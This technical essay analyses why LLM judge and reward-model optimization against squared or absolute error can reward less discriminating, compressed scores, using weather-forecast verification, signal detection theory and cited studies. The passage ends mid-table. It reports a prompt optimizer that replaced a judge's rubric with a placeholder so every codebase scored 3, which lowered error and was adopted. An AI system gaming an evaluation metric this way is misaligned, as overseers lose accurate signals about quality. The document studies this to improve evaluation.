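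For any positive correlation, skill is highest when s_f/s_o equals r. A judge that agrees imperfectly with people therefore gets its best score by varying its ratings less than people do. *Investigating How the Fractions Skill Score and Brier Divergence Skill Score Reflect Forecast Error* (Antonio, 2026) derives the same result for weather forecasts and adds that the best spread is zero if the correlation is negative. Gómez and colleagues saw the effect in simulated climate data with correlations from −0.9 to 0.9 and spreads from a tenth of the correct value to almost twice it. The data with the correct spread scored best only at the high positive correlation. At the other correlations, data with too little variation scored best.

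Suppose a judge's ratings are unbiased, have the same spread as human ratings and have a correlation of 0.5 with them. The judge's skill is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, so a constant rating would do just as well. Similarly, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Standardized Verification System (SVS) for Long-Range Forecasts (LRF)*, an unbiased forecast with the same spread as the observations beats the long-run average only if its correlation exceeds about 0.5.

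An optimizer then finds a prompt that lowers the correlation to 0.4 and the spread ratio from 1.0 to 0.4. Skill rises to 0.16 − 0 = 0.16, so the mean squared error falls by 16%. The optimizer keeps the prompt, although the judge's ratings now correlate less with the human ratings.

Shrinking the original ratings would have worked better. If the human average is 3, the developer can halve each rating's distance from 3, so that a 5 becomes a 4 and a 1 becomes a 2. The correlation stays at 0.5, the spread ratio falls to 0.5 and the skill rises to 0.25. Goddard and colleagues correct climate forecasts in a similar way, scaling them by the slope of a regression line between forecasts and observations.

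The optimizer could also have accepted a much worse prompt. The original judge's skill was 0, so even a prompt with a correlation of 0.1 and a spread ratio of 0.1 would count as an improvement, with a skill of 0.01.

### Shrinking keeps the order, but rounding destroys it

Shrinking ratings toward a fixed value never by itself changes which of two answers scores higher. If two answers are rated 5 and 4, halving their distances from 3 gives 4 and 3.5, so the first still has the higher rating. But most judges give whole-number ratings, and if 3.5 rounds up to 4, the two answers tie.

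Ties quickly become more common as the spread of scores shrinks. Suppose a judge's scores before rounding are normally distributed with a mean of 3. With a standard deviation of 1, about 38% of the scores round to 3, and two independent answers get the same whole-number rating about 27% of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.4, about 79% round to 3, and about 64% of pairs tie.

The table applies this to the judges from the worked case, assuming that each judge's scores and the human ratings are jointly normal, with a standard deviation of 1 for the human ratings. "Correct choices" is how often the judge prefers the answer that people rated higher, with a coin toss to settle ties.

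| | r | s_f/s_o | Skill before rounding | Correct choices before rounding | Ties after rounding | Correct choices after rounding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original judge | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 67% | 27% | 65% |
| Optimized judge | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 63% | 64% | 57% |
| Original judge, shrunk | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 52% | 62% |

Optimization reduces correct choices by about 4 percentage points before rounding and about 8 after. Squared error doesn't reflect this larger loss, because rounding lowers the skill of all three judges by about the same amount, 0.08, and the optimized judge still has higher skill than the original. The last row also shows that a developer who shrinks a judge's ratings should keep the decimals, since rounding them again would remove much of the benefit.

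A language model judge assigns a probability to each possible rating. Taking the most likely rating, as is usual, has an effect similar to rounding a decimal score. Suppose a judge gives one answer a 60% chance of a 3 and a 40% chance of a 4, and gives another a 60% chance of a 3 and a 40% chance of a 2. Both answers get a 3, but their average ratings are 3.4 and 2.6. *TrustJudge* (2025) uses pairs like this to prove that the most likely rating can hide a difference that the average preserves.

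*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) measured this effect by comparing several ways of turning the judge's probabilities into a verdict. Taking the most likely rating produced the most ties and the lowest accuracy, even among methods that output whole numbers. Taking the average did consistently better, whether the judge read one answer at a time, a pair or a longer list. The advantage was smaller when the judge wrote out its reasoning first, because the probabilities then tended to concentrate on a single rating, leaving less information to recover.

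### Absolute error and exact match

Squared error was the most popular measure in academic forecasting papers, followed by absolute error, according to a survey in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009). Developers of judges also use exact match, the share of answers on which the judge gives the same rating as the human. All three metrics can reward a judge for ignoring a difference it can detect.

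The metric determines which single rating is best for a group of answers that look alike to the judge. For squared error it is the mean of their human ratings, and for absolute error it is the median, as *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (2021) notes. The median is best for absolute error because raising the judge's rating slightly shrinks the error for every human rating above it and grows the error by the same amount for every human rating below it. Raising the rating therefore lowers the total error until half of the human ratings lie on each side. For exact match, the best choice is the most common human rating.

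Suppose a judge can tell detailed answers from short ones. People give the detailed answers a 3 in 20% of cases, a 4 in 60% and a 5 in 20%. They give the short answers a 2 in 40% of cases and a 4 in 60%. The averages are 4.0 and 3.2, so a judge that minimizes squared error would rate the two groups differently. A judge that minimizes absolute error would rate every answer 4, because both groups have a median of 4. A judge that maximizes exact agreement would do the same, because 4 is also the most common rating in both groups.

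Pass/fail labels can cause the same problem. If 90% of the detailed answers and 60% of the short ones are good, a judge that must output "pass" or "fail" matches the most labels by passing everything.

Recalibration can't restore the distinction between the two groups, because they now share one score. A judge never has to give up a real distinction to minimize squared error, but it may have to do so to get the best possible absolute error or exact-match rate.

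### The double penalty in weather forecasting

Weather forecasters have long known that squared error favours cautious forecasts. Suppose a storm drops 10 mm of rain on one town and none on the next. A forecast of 5 mm for both towns has a squared error of 25 + 25 = 50, and a forecast of no rain has an error of 100. A forecast that puts all 10 mm on the wrong town has an error of 100 + 100 = 200, the worst of the three, even though it is the only one that predicts a heavy storm.

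Meteorologists call this the double penalty, because the misplaced storm counts once as a false alarm and once as a miss. The penalty is largest for small features. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) estimates that misplacing a thunderstorm system by 50 km adds over a thousand times as much squared error as misplacing a planet-sized wave of the same strength by the same distance. Meteorologists have tried to reduce the penalty with scores that average the rain over a neighbourhood before comparing it with the forecast. Antonio examined two of these scores and found that both still generally favour forecasts with too little variation, one less than the other.

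The double penalty matters more when developers use squared error to train a model than when they use it only to grade forecasts. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (Subich, Husain and colleagues, 2025) examined GraphCast, a machine-learned model that had matched or beaten the leading conventional forecasts. GraphCast's five-day forecasts had lost a quarter of the real variability at a scale of about 1,250 km, and more at finer scales. For Hurricane Ian in 2022, it predicted the storm's position five days ahead to within about 125 km but made the storm unrealistically weak.

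The researchers then split squared error into two parts, one for errors in the strength of weather patterns and one for errors in where they occur. They changed the second part so that the model could no longer reduce it by weakening the patterns. After further training with this loss, the model's forecasts were realistic down to about 160 km, though the researchers had to define that limit differently because the new model had slightly too much fine detail instead of too little. Its forecasts of tropical cyclones became stronger and more accurate in intensity, while the errors in position stayed about the same. The old model had evidently predicted roughly where the storms would be, but training on squared error had made it understate their strength.

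Subich and colleagues also tracked a smaller version of GraphCast during its original training. It quickly learned to smooth out details it could not predict, then slowly restored some of them as its predictions improved. This fits the suggestion that improvements in calibration are easier to find than improvements in discrimination. Training a weather model is only an analogy for searching over prompts, but if prompt optimization follows the same pattern, a short run could stop after the judge's calibration has improved and before its discrimination has.

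Smoothing also makes it harder to compare models fairly. Subich and colleagues note that GraphCast's developers therefore blurred both its forecasts and a conventional model's by the best amount before comparing them, to check that GraphCast's advantage did not come from smoothing alone. Recalibrating two judges before comparing them follows the same logic.

Blurred forecasts do not necessarily contain less information, however. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three machine-learned models with a leading physics-based one on record-breaking heat, cold and wind in 2022. The physics-based model forecast about 95% as many cold records as occurred, while the machine-learned models forecast 10% to 48% as many. The physics-based model usually scored best on cases in which a record occurred, but at longer range it did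 considerably worse than the others on a version of squared error that also penalized false alarms. When the researchers separated miscalibration from discrimination, they found that discrimination was similar across the models and that most of the difference in scores came from miscalibration.

They compared different models, not one model before and after smoothing, so their results do not show how much discrimination any model lost through smoothing. But the results suggest that a model can understate extremes and still separate likely records from unlikely ones about as well as competing models. Weather models have an advantage over most judges because they output continuous values. A storm forecast at half its real strength still stands out from calm weather, but a judge limited to whole-number scores gives a 3 to two answers it would otherwise have scored 3.4 and 2.6.

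## What has happened when judge prompts were optimized?

An optimizer that accepts any prompt with a lower error can accept a judge that gives every answer the same score, and at least one optimizer has done so. Wahi (2026) describes the case in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a report on several months of running such optimizers in production.

Most other results are harder to interpret because researchers usually report error or agreement, and both can improve without any gain in discrimination. But in some cases the published figures are enough to work out how discrimination changed, and it did not always get worse.

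### The deleted rubric

Wahi's judge rated codebases from 1 to 5 on qualities such as readability and robustness. Its ratings differed from expert reviewers' ratings of the same codebases by 0.96 points on average. An optimizer rewrote the judge's instructions to reduce this error.

In an early prototype, the optimizer wrote a prompt that replaced the entire scoring rubric with a placeholder, "Core Rubrics" between two rows of dots. The judge then wrote prose without the expected ratings, so the program that read its output filled in a 3 for every quality. The mean absolute error fell to 0.92, because a constant 3 was closer to the human ratings than the original judge's mix of 4s and 5s, and the optimizer adopted the new prompt. According to Wahi, only a human audit caught the mistake.

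The new judge rated every codebase 3, so its error of 0.92 is the average distance between the human ratings and 3. By this measure, the original judge was slightly worse than giving every codebase a 3 without reading it. The original may still have ranked the codebases fairly well, whereas the new judge had zero resolution because it couldn't tell them apart. The two error figures don't measure ranking, so the size of the loss is unknown.

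The accident depended on the default rating. Dropbox counted unreadable output as completely wrong, and under that rule the optimizer would have rejected this prompt. But the rule would not have stopped a prompt that told the judge to always answer 3 in the correct format.

### Six rounds of revision

Wahi also reports six rounds of work on a code-quality judge, which rated 54 repositories. The judge's main problem was leniency. For example, one service kept allocating memory without releasing it, and the judge rated its robustness 4, while an expert rated it 1. The table shows what changed in each round, with the number of exact matches calculated from Wahi's percentages.

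| Round | Change to the prompt | Exact matches (of 54) | Exact match | Mean absolute error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Starting rubric | 25 | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Tighter definitions of each score | 24 | 44.4% | 0.69 |
| 3 | Maximum score for code with backend memory leaks | 25 | 46.3% | 0.69 |
| 4 | Written verification steps | 24 | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Maximum score for a similar fault in user interfaces | 23 | 42.6% | 0.72 |
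| 6 | Reasoning before the score instead of after it | 28 | 51.9% | 0.57 |

Rounds 2 to 5 changed what the prompt told the judge to value, with almost no improvement. Round 6 kept the rubric and only reversed the order of the output, so that the judge had to write its justification before its score. The gain over the starting prompt was 5.6 percentage points, or three repositories. Wahi reports a gain of 9.3 points, which is measured from round 5, the worst of the six. Wahi ran each prompt once and notes that repeating an unchanged test usually changed the result by at most one case.

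Senior engineers scored only 15 of the 54 repositories. A language model labelled the other 39, after Wahi had tuned it to come within 0.3 points of the engineers on average. For most of the test set, the table therefore shows how well one model agrees with another. The 15 human-labelled repositories were also used to tune the judge's prompt, which matched 80% of their labels but only 51.9% of the labels on all 54. If the full result includes the same 12 matches, the judge matched 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

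Rounds 3 and 5 are the most interesting for discrimination. Capping the score for leaking code should lower the ratings of repositories with that fault and leave the rest alone, which would add a real distinction. Exact match would capture little of this benefit, because a rating lowered from 4 to 2 would still count as a miss if the label was 1. Mean absolute error would fall by about 0.04 for each such repository, but it did not fall in either round. Either the rule rarely took effect or the judge's other ratings got worse.

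### Gains that depended on the mix of scores

Kleinkop and colleagues ran a larger test with five optimizers: GEPA, SIMBA, rubric rewriting and two ways of searching for good examples. They used 600 German and English shopping conversations with chatbots. People had rated these from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalization, and the researchers averaged the three ratings into one reference score. Two judge models, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemma 4, rated streams of 500 conversation turns. At six points in each stream, an optimizer could revise the prompt using only the turns the judge had already rated. The researchers measured success mainly by mean absolute error.

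One experiment used streams in which the distribution of reference scores changed abruptly after turn 214. The table shows how much lower the error was than with the original prompt, for streams in which the low scores came first. Each figure is the median of three runs, and a negative figure means the original prompt did better.

| Judge model and optimizer | Before the shift | Just after | After the next revision | End of stream |
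| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT, rubric rewriting | 58.0% | −12.1% | 10.8% | 24.9% |
| GPT, GEPA | 52.8% | 1.1% | 16.5% | 16.3% |
| GPT, GEPA then example search | 50.6% | 20.5% | 25.9% | 27.0% |
| Gemma, rubric rewriting | 59.2% | −11.0% | 16.0% | 38.6% |
| Gemma, SIMBA | 58.7% | 31.3% | 45.8% | 51.0% |
| Gemma, example search | 39.7% | 39.5% | 33.8% | 32.1% |

The researchers tested twelve combinations of judge model and optimizer on three kinds of stream. For all twelve, the optimized prompt's advantage over the original prompt shrank just after the shift. By the end, all twelve again had a lower error than the original prompt, but for most the advantage was still smaller than before the shift.

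This pattern suggests that the optimizers had partly fitted the judge to the level of the recent scores. Suppose people's ratings average 2 before the shift and 4 after it, and the original judge's ratings average 3 in both periods. A new prompt that lowers every rating by one point removes the bias before the shift but doubles it afterwards. The new prompt doesn't change how the judge ranks the conversations, so its discrimination stays the same.

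But a loss of discrimination could produce the same figures. A rewritten rubric might fit the early conversations so closely that the judge can no longer tell good later conversations from bad ones. Kleinkop and colleagues say their results are consistent with specialization to earlier feedback but do not prove that overfitting caused the decline.

For the GPT judge, part of the decline also comes from a stronger baseline. The published figures imply that the unchanged original prompt's error fell from a little over 0.8 before the shift to a little over 0.6 after it, so the new prompts had a lower error to beat. This does not explain the decline for Gemma, where the original prompt's error stayed near 0.9 while the rewritten rubric's error tripled, from 0.34 to 1.04.

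Example search with Gemma is the exception, with an error that stayed between 0.53 and 0.57 throughout. A gain that persists when the level of the scores changes is more likely to come from reading the conversations better, but mean absolute error cannot confirm this.

Revising the prompt more often reduced the GPT judge's error. When the researchers triggered a revision whenever the error on the last 20 turns reached 0.4, overall error fell from 0.53 to 0.47 with rubric rewriting and from 0.59 to 0.49 with GEPA. But more frequent updates would also help a program that ignored the conversations and always gave the average of the latest reference scores. Finding out whether the judges had learned more than this average would require comparing how well the old and new prompts rank the same turns.

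### Threshold and sensitivity

A judge can pass fewer bad answers because it has become stricter or because it has become better at recognizing them. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study tasks such as hearing a faint tone in noise, separates these two changes. It assumes that each answer gives the judge some amount of evidence that it is good, and that the judge passes the answer if this amount exceeds a threshold. Good answers tend to produce more evidence than bad ones, but some bad answers produce more than some good ones.

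Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the averages of the two groups in standard deviations. Psychologists call the position of the threshold the criterion, or c. If the evidence follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, two rates are enough to calculate both numbers:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

H is the share of good answers that the judge passes, and F is the share of bad answers it passes. The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher c means a stricter judge.

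| | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good answers passed | 84% | 50% |
| Bad answers passed | 50% | 16% |
| d′ | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| c | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Agreement with labels if 90% of answers are good | 81% | 53% |
| Share of passed answers that are good, if half of all answers are good | 63% | 76% |

These two judges have the same evidence and differ only in their threshold for passing an answer. If they reported that evidence as a score, each would have an AUC of 0.76. Optimizing for agreement on a test set of mostly good answers would strongly favor the lenient judge, while optimizing for the share of passed answers that are good would favor the strict one. Neither choice would improve sensitivity, the ability to tell good answers from bad ones.

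Threshold and sensitivity do not correspond exactly to REL and RES. Sensitivity (d′) describes the evidence behind a verdict, while RES describes only the scores that the judge reports. If the threshold is so low that a judge passes everything, its verdicts have a RES of zero even though d′ has not changed. A shift in threshold can therefore lower the RES of a judge that outputs only "pass" or "fail".

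Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, applied this theory to three small language models answering trivia questions, using the probability each model assigned to its own answer as the evidence. At one setting, a Llama model looked better calibrated than a Mistral model, with an ECE of 0.089 against 0.112. But Mistral had higher sensitivity, 1.97 against 1.39, on a version of d′ that allows the two groups to have different spreads. Cacioli concludes that the models need different remedies, and that Mistral needs a different threshold more than better evidence.

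That example is less clear than it looks, because Llama has the higher AUC, 0.773 to Mistral's 0.713. Unlike AUC, the version of d′ that Cacioli used assumes bell curves. Mistral's sensitivity also dropped to between 1.45 and 1.59 when Cacioli grouped the scores differently. The distinction between threshold and sensitivity is still useful, but a single estimate of d′ can mislead when the data do not fit the assumed bell curves.

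### Changes in wording that move the threshold

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) found that more detailed prompts made judges stricter with little change in accuracy. It compared 60 judge designs, which combined ten models, three levels of prompt detail and two levels of reasoning effort. Each judge saw 600 difficult questions with a verified answer and an answer written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, and decided whether Gemini's answer was correct. Accuracy averaged 96.5%, and the level of prompt detail changed it by only 0.4 points on average.

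Leniency fell from 81.3% with the shortest prompts to 52.4% with the longest. The researchers define leniency as the share of a judge's errors in which it accepts a wrong answer, not the share of wrong answers it accepts, which would be much smaller. A judge with 96.5% accuracy makes about 21 errors on 600 answers. With the shortest prompts, it would accept about 17 wrong answers and reject 4 correct ones. With the longest, it would accept about 11 and reject 10. The drop in leniency would therefore come from accepting about six fewer wrong answers and rejecting about six more correct ones.

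A higher threshold would trade one kind of error for the other. But each judge made so few errors that a modest change in sensitivity would be hard to see. The labels add to the uncertainty. When at least 90% of the designs agreed on an answer, as they did for 553 of the 600, the researchers took the majority verdict as correct, so a mistake that nearly all of the judges shared would not count as an error.

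Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, estimated d′ and c directly. They asked three language models to look for errors in 465 correct and 929 incorrect step-by-step solutions to maths problems. In some runs, the conversation already contained an exercise in which the model had checked and repaired a different solution. They worded the new task in five ways and used each wording unchanged both with and without the earlier exercise.

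The earlier exercise made the models less likely to report an error in a correct solution. Compared with an unrelated exercise of similar length, it reduced these false alarms by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points across all 15 combinations of three models and five prompt wordings. Compared with no earlier exercise, the threshold also moved towards leniency in all 15, and 13 of those shifts remained significant after a correction for multiple tests. No change in d′ was significant after the correction, but the test for d′ was only half as sensitive and most of the estimates were slightly positive, so a small improvement is possible.

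The extra leniency probably helped the models. When one of the researchers checked 50 of one model's false alarms by hand, 41 were plainly wrong. In the main comparison, detection of real errors fell by at most 1.6 points, while false alarms fell by 2.8 to 6.5 points. Most of the change came from a higher threshold for reporting errors, though a developer who saw only the lower false-alarm rate might conclude that the models had become better at recognizing them.

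Other wording did reduce sensitivity (d′). In a related experiment, the researchers added a statement about what would happen after the check, such as that the same model would have to repair any errors. On the two Qwen models, all 13 statistically significant changes in d′ were decreases. The third model, Ministral, had one significant change, an increase. No optimizer wrote these prompts, but the results are direct evidence that a small addition can make a judge worse at telling correct work from incorrect work.

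### Cases in which discrimination may have improved

Prompt optimization can also let a judge make distinctions that it did not make before. In *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) used GEPA on judges that check customer-support conversations at Nubank, a large digital bank. Three analysts labelled each conversation and explained their decisions. GPT-4.1-mini was the judge, and GPT-5.1 used the analysts' explanations to propose better prompts.

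On one task, GPT-4.1-mini put every test conversation in the same class when given the original prompt, so its verdicts had no discrimination. Its agreement with the larger GPT-4.1 was zero on Cohen's kappa, a measure that subtracts the agreement expected by chance. With the optimized prompt, kappa was 0.745. Identical verdicts cannot produce a kappa above zero, so the judge must have given different verdicts to different conversations.

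Kappa here measures agreement between two models, though, and both could be applying the same bad rule. Accuracy against the analysts' labels rose only from 77.8% to 82.0% on this task. The 77.8% is puzzling, because the larger class made up about 51% of the conversations, so a judge that put everything in one class could have scored only about 51%. The kappa and accuracy results may come from different runs.

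A check on card-delivery data provides stronger evidence. For a judge that only answers yes or no, AUC is the average of its accuracy on positive cases and its accuracy on negative cases. Gupta and colleagues report only overall accuracy, but we can calculate the possible range of AUC from that and the class sizes. The larger class contained 56.6% of the conversations. The original prompt had an accuracy of 58.1%, so its AUC was between 0.52 and 0.63. The optimized prompt had an accuracy of 73.0%, so its AUC was between 0.69 and 0.76. The ranges do not overlap, so discrimination improved on this task.

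The set-up probably helped, because the two classes were of similar size and a judge could not get far above 57% by favouring one of them. The original judge was barely above that level, so it had little discrimination to lose. The analysts' explanations also gave the optimizer specific reasons for each label, which a numerical error alone would not have provided.

Accuracy rose more on a third task, from 68.9% to 88.9%, but 78% of the conversations in that task belonged to one class. The same calculation puts AUC between 0.44 and 0.80 before optimization and between 0.75 and 0.93 after. Discrimination probably improved, but these figures could also come from a judge that only started choosing the common class more often.

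The evidence is more ambiguous for Weaver, a system that combines many judges and reward models to select among repeated answers. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) optimized judge prompts with 250 labels. Precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, rose by 9% on MATH500, a set of competition maths problems. The judges accepted fewer wrong answers and became more conservative.

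Accepting fewer wrong answers helps if a developer uses the judge as a filter, but a stricter threshold is enough to explain the result. In the example of the lenient and strict judges, precision rises from 63% to 76% with no change in d′. To show better discrimination, the new prompts would have to accept fewer wrong answers without rejecting many more correct ones.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues also measured how often the top-scoring answer to a question was correct, which is what matters for best-of-n selection. Replacing a single score from their best judge with five scores from five different prompts lowered this figure from 90.2% to 88.1% on MATH500 and from 61.1% to 57.2% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. On MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, it rose from 79.5% to 80.8%. The study added prompts rather than optimizing existing ones, but the results show that the choice of prompt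 can make selection better or worse.

*CogEvol* (2026) trained models to generate slides and interactive web pages for teaching, with part of the reward coming from a judge that reads screenshots. The judge's scores tended to bunch near the top of the scale, so the developers revised its prompts to give each score a concrete description. On 500 pages from one model, the share with full marks for scientific correctness then fell from 91% to 3%, and the average score fell from 4.88 to 3.54 out of 5.

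The scores spread out after the revision. Before it, 91% of pages had the top score, so at least 83% of randomly chosen pairs must have tied. Afterward, 3% of pages had a 5, 62% had a 4 and 35% had lower scores, so at most 51% of pairs could tie. Lower scores alone are not necessarily more informative, since a judge that gave every page a 3 would also give no top scores.

The new scores also matched human rankings better, with the rank correlation rising from 0.672 to 0.741 on 128 pages that a person had rated for overall quality. Subtracting the same amount from every score would not have changed this correlation, so the revision did more than make the judge harsher. With 128 pages, each correlation is uncertain by roughly 0.05. The developers also used agreement with human ratings to choose among candidate prompts. If they used the same pages for that, the gain is probably overstated.

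Among these optimization studies, CogEvol's rank correlation comes closest to a direct comparison of discrimination before and after optimization. The studies' main results do not include AUC, resolution or rankings of answers to the same prompt. Unlike the optimizers that minimized average error, CogEvol evaluated each revision by the spread of the judge's scores and their agreement with human rankings, so a prompt that made the judge more cautious but less informative would have looked worse.

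Even so, the correlation pools pages from eight prompts and two models of very different ability. A judge could raise the correlation by recognizing which model wrote a page or which topic was harder, without getting better at choosing between two pages on the same topic. The sample contains 16 pages for each prompt, so the developers could use the same ratings to check whether the judge got better at those choices.

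## What has happened when judges and reward models were trained?

Training a judge's weights has usually improved calibration and discrimination together. Training on tens of thousands of labels can teach a model new distinctions, while a new prompt can only change how it uses what it has already learned. In a few experiments, though, a change to the training method lowered the error but also slightly lowered the correlation with the labels. In another, calibration kept improving after accuracy had stopped improving. None of these studies splits the error into REL and RES, so the evidence comes from pairs of measures such as accuracy and ECE.

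### What the Bradley–Terry loss rewards

Most scalar reward models learn from preference pairs. For one pair, the Bradley–Terry loss is

loss = −log σ(r₁ − r₂)

Here r₁ is the reward for the chosen answer, r₂ is the reward for the rejected one, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) turns the difference into a probability. In the egg example, the rewards of 2.1 and 0.7 give a 0.80 chance that a person prefers the detailed answer. The loss is 0.22 if the person prefers it and 1.62 if not.

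Adding a constant k to the rewards of all answers to one prompt leaves the loss unchanged, because (r₁ + k) − (r₂ + k) = r₁ − r₂. The constant can differ between prompts, so a reward model could give 2.1 and 0.7 to the answers about eggs and −50 and −52 to two much better answers about tax law without increasing the loss. The same is true of the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to longer lists. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) note in *Calibrated Preference Learning* that multiplying all of that model's weights by one factor changes nothing. Each weight is e^r, so this is the same as adding a constant to every reward.

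Multiplying the rewards by a positive number also keeps the answers in order, but it changes the probabilities. Suppose 80% of people prefer the detailed answer about eggs:

| Rewards multiplied by | Probability for the detailed answer | Average loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.62 |

The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the predicted probability matches the share of people who prefer the answer, so training on it rewards calibration as well as correct ranking. It is the log score applied to pairs. As with the log score elsewhere, a model can in principle lower its loss by becoming better calibrated even if it gets worse at picking the preferred answer. For example, a reward model that picks the preferred answer in 70% of pairs but always gives its pick a probability of 0.95 has an average loss of 0.93. A model that is right in only 60% of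 pairs but always gives its pick a probability of 0.60 has a lower average loss, 0.67.

Reward model training can easily avoid this trade by shrinking the weights of the final layer, which scales down the rewards. Multiplying the better model's rewards by about 0.29 would bring its probability down to 0.70 and its loss to 0.61. A prompt optimizer has no equally simple way to rescale a judge's scores.

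### When smaller margins change the order

The margin is the difference between two rewards. Noisy labels, label smoothing and regularization all make margins smaller, but in the simplest cases they don't change which reward is higher.

Suppose a share q of people prefer an answer, and each label then has a chance ε of flipping at random. The share of labels that favour the answer becomes

1/2 + (1 − 2ε)(q − 1/2)

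With q = 0.8 and ε = 0.2, this share is 0.68, and the best margin falls from 1.39 to 0.75. The preferred answer still gets the higher reward as long as fewer than half of the labels flip, but training takes more labels to find the right order. The number required to detect a slight preference grows with 1 / (1 − 2ε)². In SHP, the collection of forum preferences, an estimated 47.77% of labels are noisy. If random flips caused all of that noise, detecting a slight preference would take about 500 times as many labels as without noise.

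Systematic labeling errors can cause a reward model to rank wrong answers above correct ones. If hurried annotators choose a long wrong answer over a short correct one 60% of the time, a reward model trained on their labels will learn to score the long answer higher, and more such labels will only reinforce the error.

Label smoothing imitates random flips on purpose. Instead of treating the chosen answer as certainly better, the developer treats it as better with probability 1 − α:

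loss = −(1 − α) log σ(r₁ − r₂) − α log σ(r₂ − r₁)

Without smoothing, the loss on a pair that everyone labels the same way keeps falling as the margin grows. With smoothing at α = 0.1, the loss is lowest at a margin of log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. Smoothing therefore limits overconfidence but does not, on its own, change which answer should get the higher reward.

Regularization discourages large weights, and it can change how a model ranks answers because it does not shrink all weights equally. In ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty λ on squared weights, each weight is multiplied by s / (s + λ) if the features are uncorrelated, where s measures how much the feature varies in the training data. Suppose that without the penalty, a model would give 1.5 points for correctness and 1.0 for length, so a short correct answer scores higher than a long wrong one. If length varies a lot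 in the data (s = 100) and correctness only a little (s = 10), a penalty of 10 reduces the weights to 0.75 for correctness and 0.91 for length. The long wrong answer then scores higher, and recalibration cannot correct this because it keeps the order.

### Losses for numerical ratings

Developers who train a judge to write a rating from 1 to 5 usually treat the rating as just another word. The standard loss, cross-entropy, is −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability that the judge gives to the human rating y. Chiang, Lee and Lukasik (2025) point out in *TRACT* that this loss ignores how far the wrong ratings are from the human rating. Suppose the human rating is 1 and the judge gives it a probability of 0.4. The loss is 0.92 whether the judge puts the remaining 0.6 on a rating of 2 or 5.

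The alternative is to average the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, and train on the squared error of that average. In the example, the averages are 1.6 and 3.4, and the squared errors are 0.36 and 5.76. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, both losses would lead to the same average rating. Cross-entropy is a log score, so minimizing it gives each rating its true probability, and the average under those probabilities also minimizes squared error. Real training doesn't reach that minimum, so the choice of loss matters.

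TRACT uses cross-entropy loss for the judge's written reasoning and squared error for its rating. Chiang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on about 100,000 answers that GPT-4 had rated and explained. They then had the trained model write its own explanations and used these, with the original ratings, to train a fresh copy of Mistral. The final judge's ratings had an average correlation of 0.650 with the labels on four test sets, compared with 0.557 for standard cross-entropy training. Skipping the training on the model's own explanations lowered the correlation by 0.094.

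The comparison overstates the effect of the loss, because the standard judge used its most likely rating and TRACT used the average. But averaging alone seems to account for only a small part of the gain. *REAL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) quotes figures from earlier papers for Prometheus 2, a judge of the same size, whose correlation rose only from 0.591 to 0.607 when the average replaced the most likely rating.

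### Does minimizing squared error maximize correlation?

Zhang and colleagues prove that it does, under certain conditions. Let μ be the average label for a given input, meaning the prompt and the answer together. The proof assumes that the labels vary, that μ varies, and that the judge's written reasoning contains no information about the label beyond what is in the input. The judge's score can be any real number.

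The score with the lowest expected squared error is μ itself. For correlation, the proof shows that a score's covariance with the labels equals its covariance with μ, because the rest of the variation in the labels is unpredictable. It follows that

correlation(score, label) = correlation(score, μ) × sd(μ) / sd(label)

where sd is the standard deviation. No judge can change the ratio of standard deviations, and the correlation between the score and μ is at most 1. It reaches 1 when the score is μ multiplied by a positive number, plus any constant. Since μ meets this condition, the judge with the lowest squared error also has the highest possible correlation.

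This result applies only at the exact minimum. Elsewhere, squared error and correlation can fall together. In an earlier example, a judge's squared error fell by 16% because its ratings became less spread out, even though its correlation fell from 0.5 to 0.4. Both versions of that judge were far from the minimum.

The theorem concerns correlation across all prompts, but the same proof works for the answers to a single prompt, provided that μ differs between them. A judge that gives μ exactly therefore also has the best possible correlation within each prompt. But a judge that only approximates μ can reduce its overall error by learning which prompts tend to get high ratings, without getting better at comparing answers to the same prompt.

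A judge that gives whole-number ratings can fail to distinguish better answers from worse ones even when its squared error is as low as possible. If μ is 3.1 for one group of answers and 3.4 for another, the whole-number rating with the lowest squared error is 3 for both. Rating the better group 4 would preserve the difference and make the ratings correlate with the labels, but it would increase the squared error.

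### Joint gains and small trades in REAL

Zhang and colleagues also trained judges with reinforcement learning, using a reward that increases as squared error falls. The training makes reasoning that led to an accurate score more likely, and it directly adjusts the probabilities of the ratings. Starting from a 7-billion-parameter judge trained with TRACT, this training reduced the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) from 1.103 to 0.968 and raised the correlation from 0.632 to 0.679. Rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the scores, also rose, from 0.622 to 0.662.

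Some variations on the method did produce a trade:

| Training set-up | Typical error | Correlation | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
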